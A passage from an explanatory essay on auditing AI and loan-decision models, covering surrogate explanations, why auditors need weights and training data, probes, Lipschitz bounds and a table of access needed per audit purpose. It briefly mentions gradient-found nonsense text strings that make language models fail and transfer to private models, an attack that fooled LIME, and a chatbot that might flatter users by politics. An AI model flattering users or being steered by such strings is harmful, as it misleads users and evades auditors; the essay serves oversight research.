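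One remedy is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, so a second method can detect what the first misses. Sullivan warns that nobody has a rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and that using several at once may confuse people outside engineering teams.

Sullivan's reply shows that Rudin's argument is too broad, since an explanation that is wrong in some cases can still be useful in others. But physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and they have other laws for those conditions. A refused applicant does not know where a surrogate fails. Someone has to query the black-box model to find out whether the surrogate holds in the applicant's case.

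### What weights, data and documents add

Some questions about a model stay unanswered however many queries an auditor makes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need access to the model's internals and to information about how its developer built and used it.

Having the weights makes it much faster to search for inputs on which the model fails. They let an auditor calculate the gradient, which is how the output responds to each input number, all at once, whereas an auditor limited to queries has to estimate it by changing the numbers one at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so one estimate takes 150,529 queries. For a loan form with 25 numerical fields it takes 26, and the advantage nearly disappears. For language models, gradients also lead auditors to a different kind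 of failure, caused by strings of text that look like nonsense to people and that nobody would think to type. Auditors without the weights can sometimes find these strings on a public model and try them on the private one.

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that the model lacks a behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. Test conversations can reveal this behavior but can't rule it out. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model could not treat them differently. In practice, an auditor looks for the distinction by training a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than a known absence of the distinction, because a better probe might find it. A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses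 the distinction.

An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can look for abilities that the developer has suppressed, because training on a few new examples can bring them back.

The training data can show where a fault came from. If loan officers had refused everyone from the district for years, their decisions would be in the data, and the lender would know what to correct. Source code would show whether the refusals come from the model or from a filter placed in front of it, a difference that queries can't detect. Documents may record why someone added the filter. The developer's own test results also help auditors decide where to look first.

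Developers worry that inside access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit the risk, including systems that run an auditor's code without releasing the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

### The limits of looking inside

An auditor who has a model's weights may still not understand them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting internal activity are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem. In the tests with planted faults, such tools brought uneven and often small gains, so an auditor should not rely on them alone.

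Weights can also support a guarantee that doesn't depend on interpreting what the layers represent. In a ReLU network, anyone with the weights can calculate a limit on the factor by which each layer increases the distance between two inputs. The product of these limits is a Lipschitz bound for the raw output. If the limits in a two-layer loan model are 4 and 0.005 per thousand, the output changes by at most 0.02 per thousand. The bound gets looser with depth because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum factor. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would usually be too loose to be useful.

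### The least access for each purpose

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that query access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, but does not settle when auditors need stronger access. The answer depends on what they want to establish. A published transparent model could replace the queries in every row of the table below, provided that the owner actually uses that model.

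| Purpose | Least access that serves it | What requires more |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Queries, plus cases with known outcomes. A surrogate can suggest which cases to try. | Tracing a fault to its source requires the training data or code. |
| Recourse | Queries on variants of the person's own application, plus rules about what the person can change | A promise that covers a whole range of applications requires a bound calculated from the model's internals. |
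| Contesting a decision based on wrong data | The person's recorded data and one query with the correct data | Showing who made the mistake requires the owner's records. |
| Contesting the use of a forbidden field | Two queries that differ only in that field | Detecting a proxy also requires data on real people, and proving intent requires documents. |
| Certifying an error rate | Random queries from a stated population, with known outcomes | Proving that the owner uses the same model for real decisions requires a commitment or an inspection. |
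| Certifying that something never happens | Weights from which someone can prove it, or a transparent model | For large networks, such a proof may be out of reach even with full access. |
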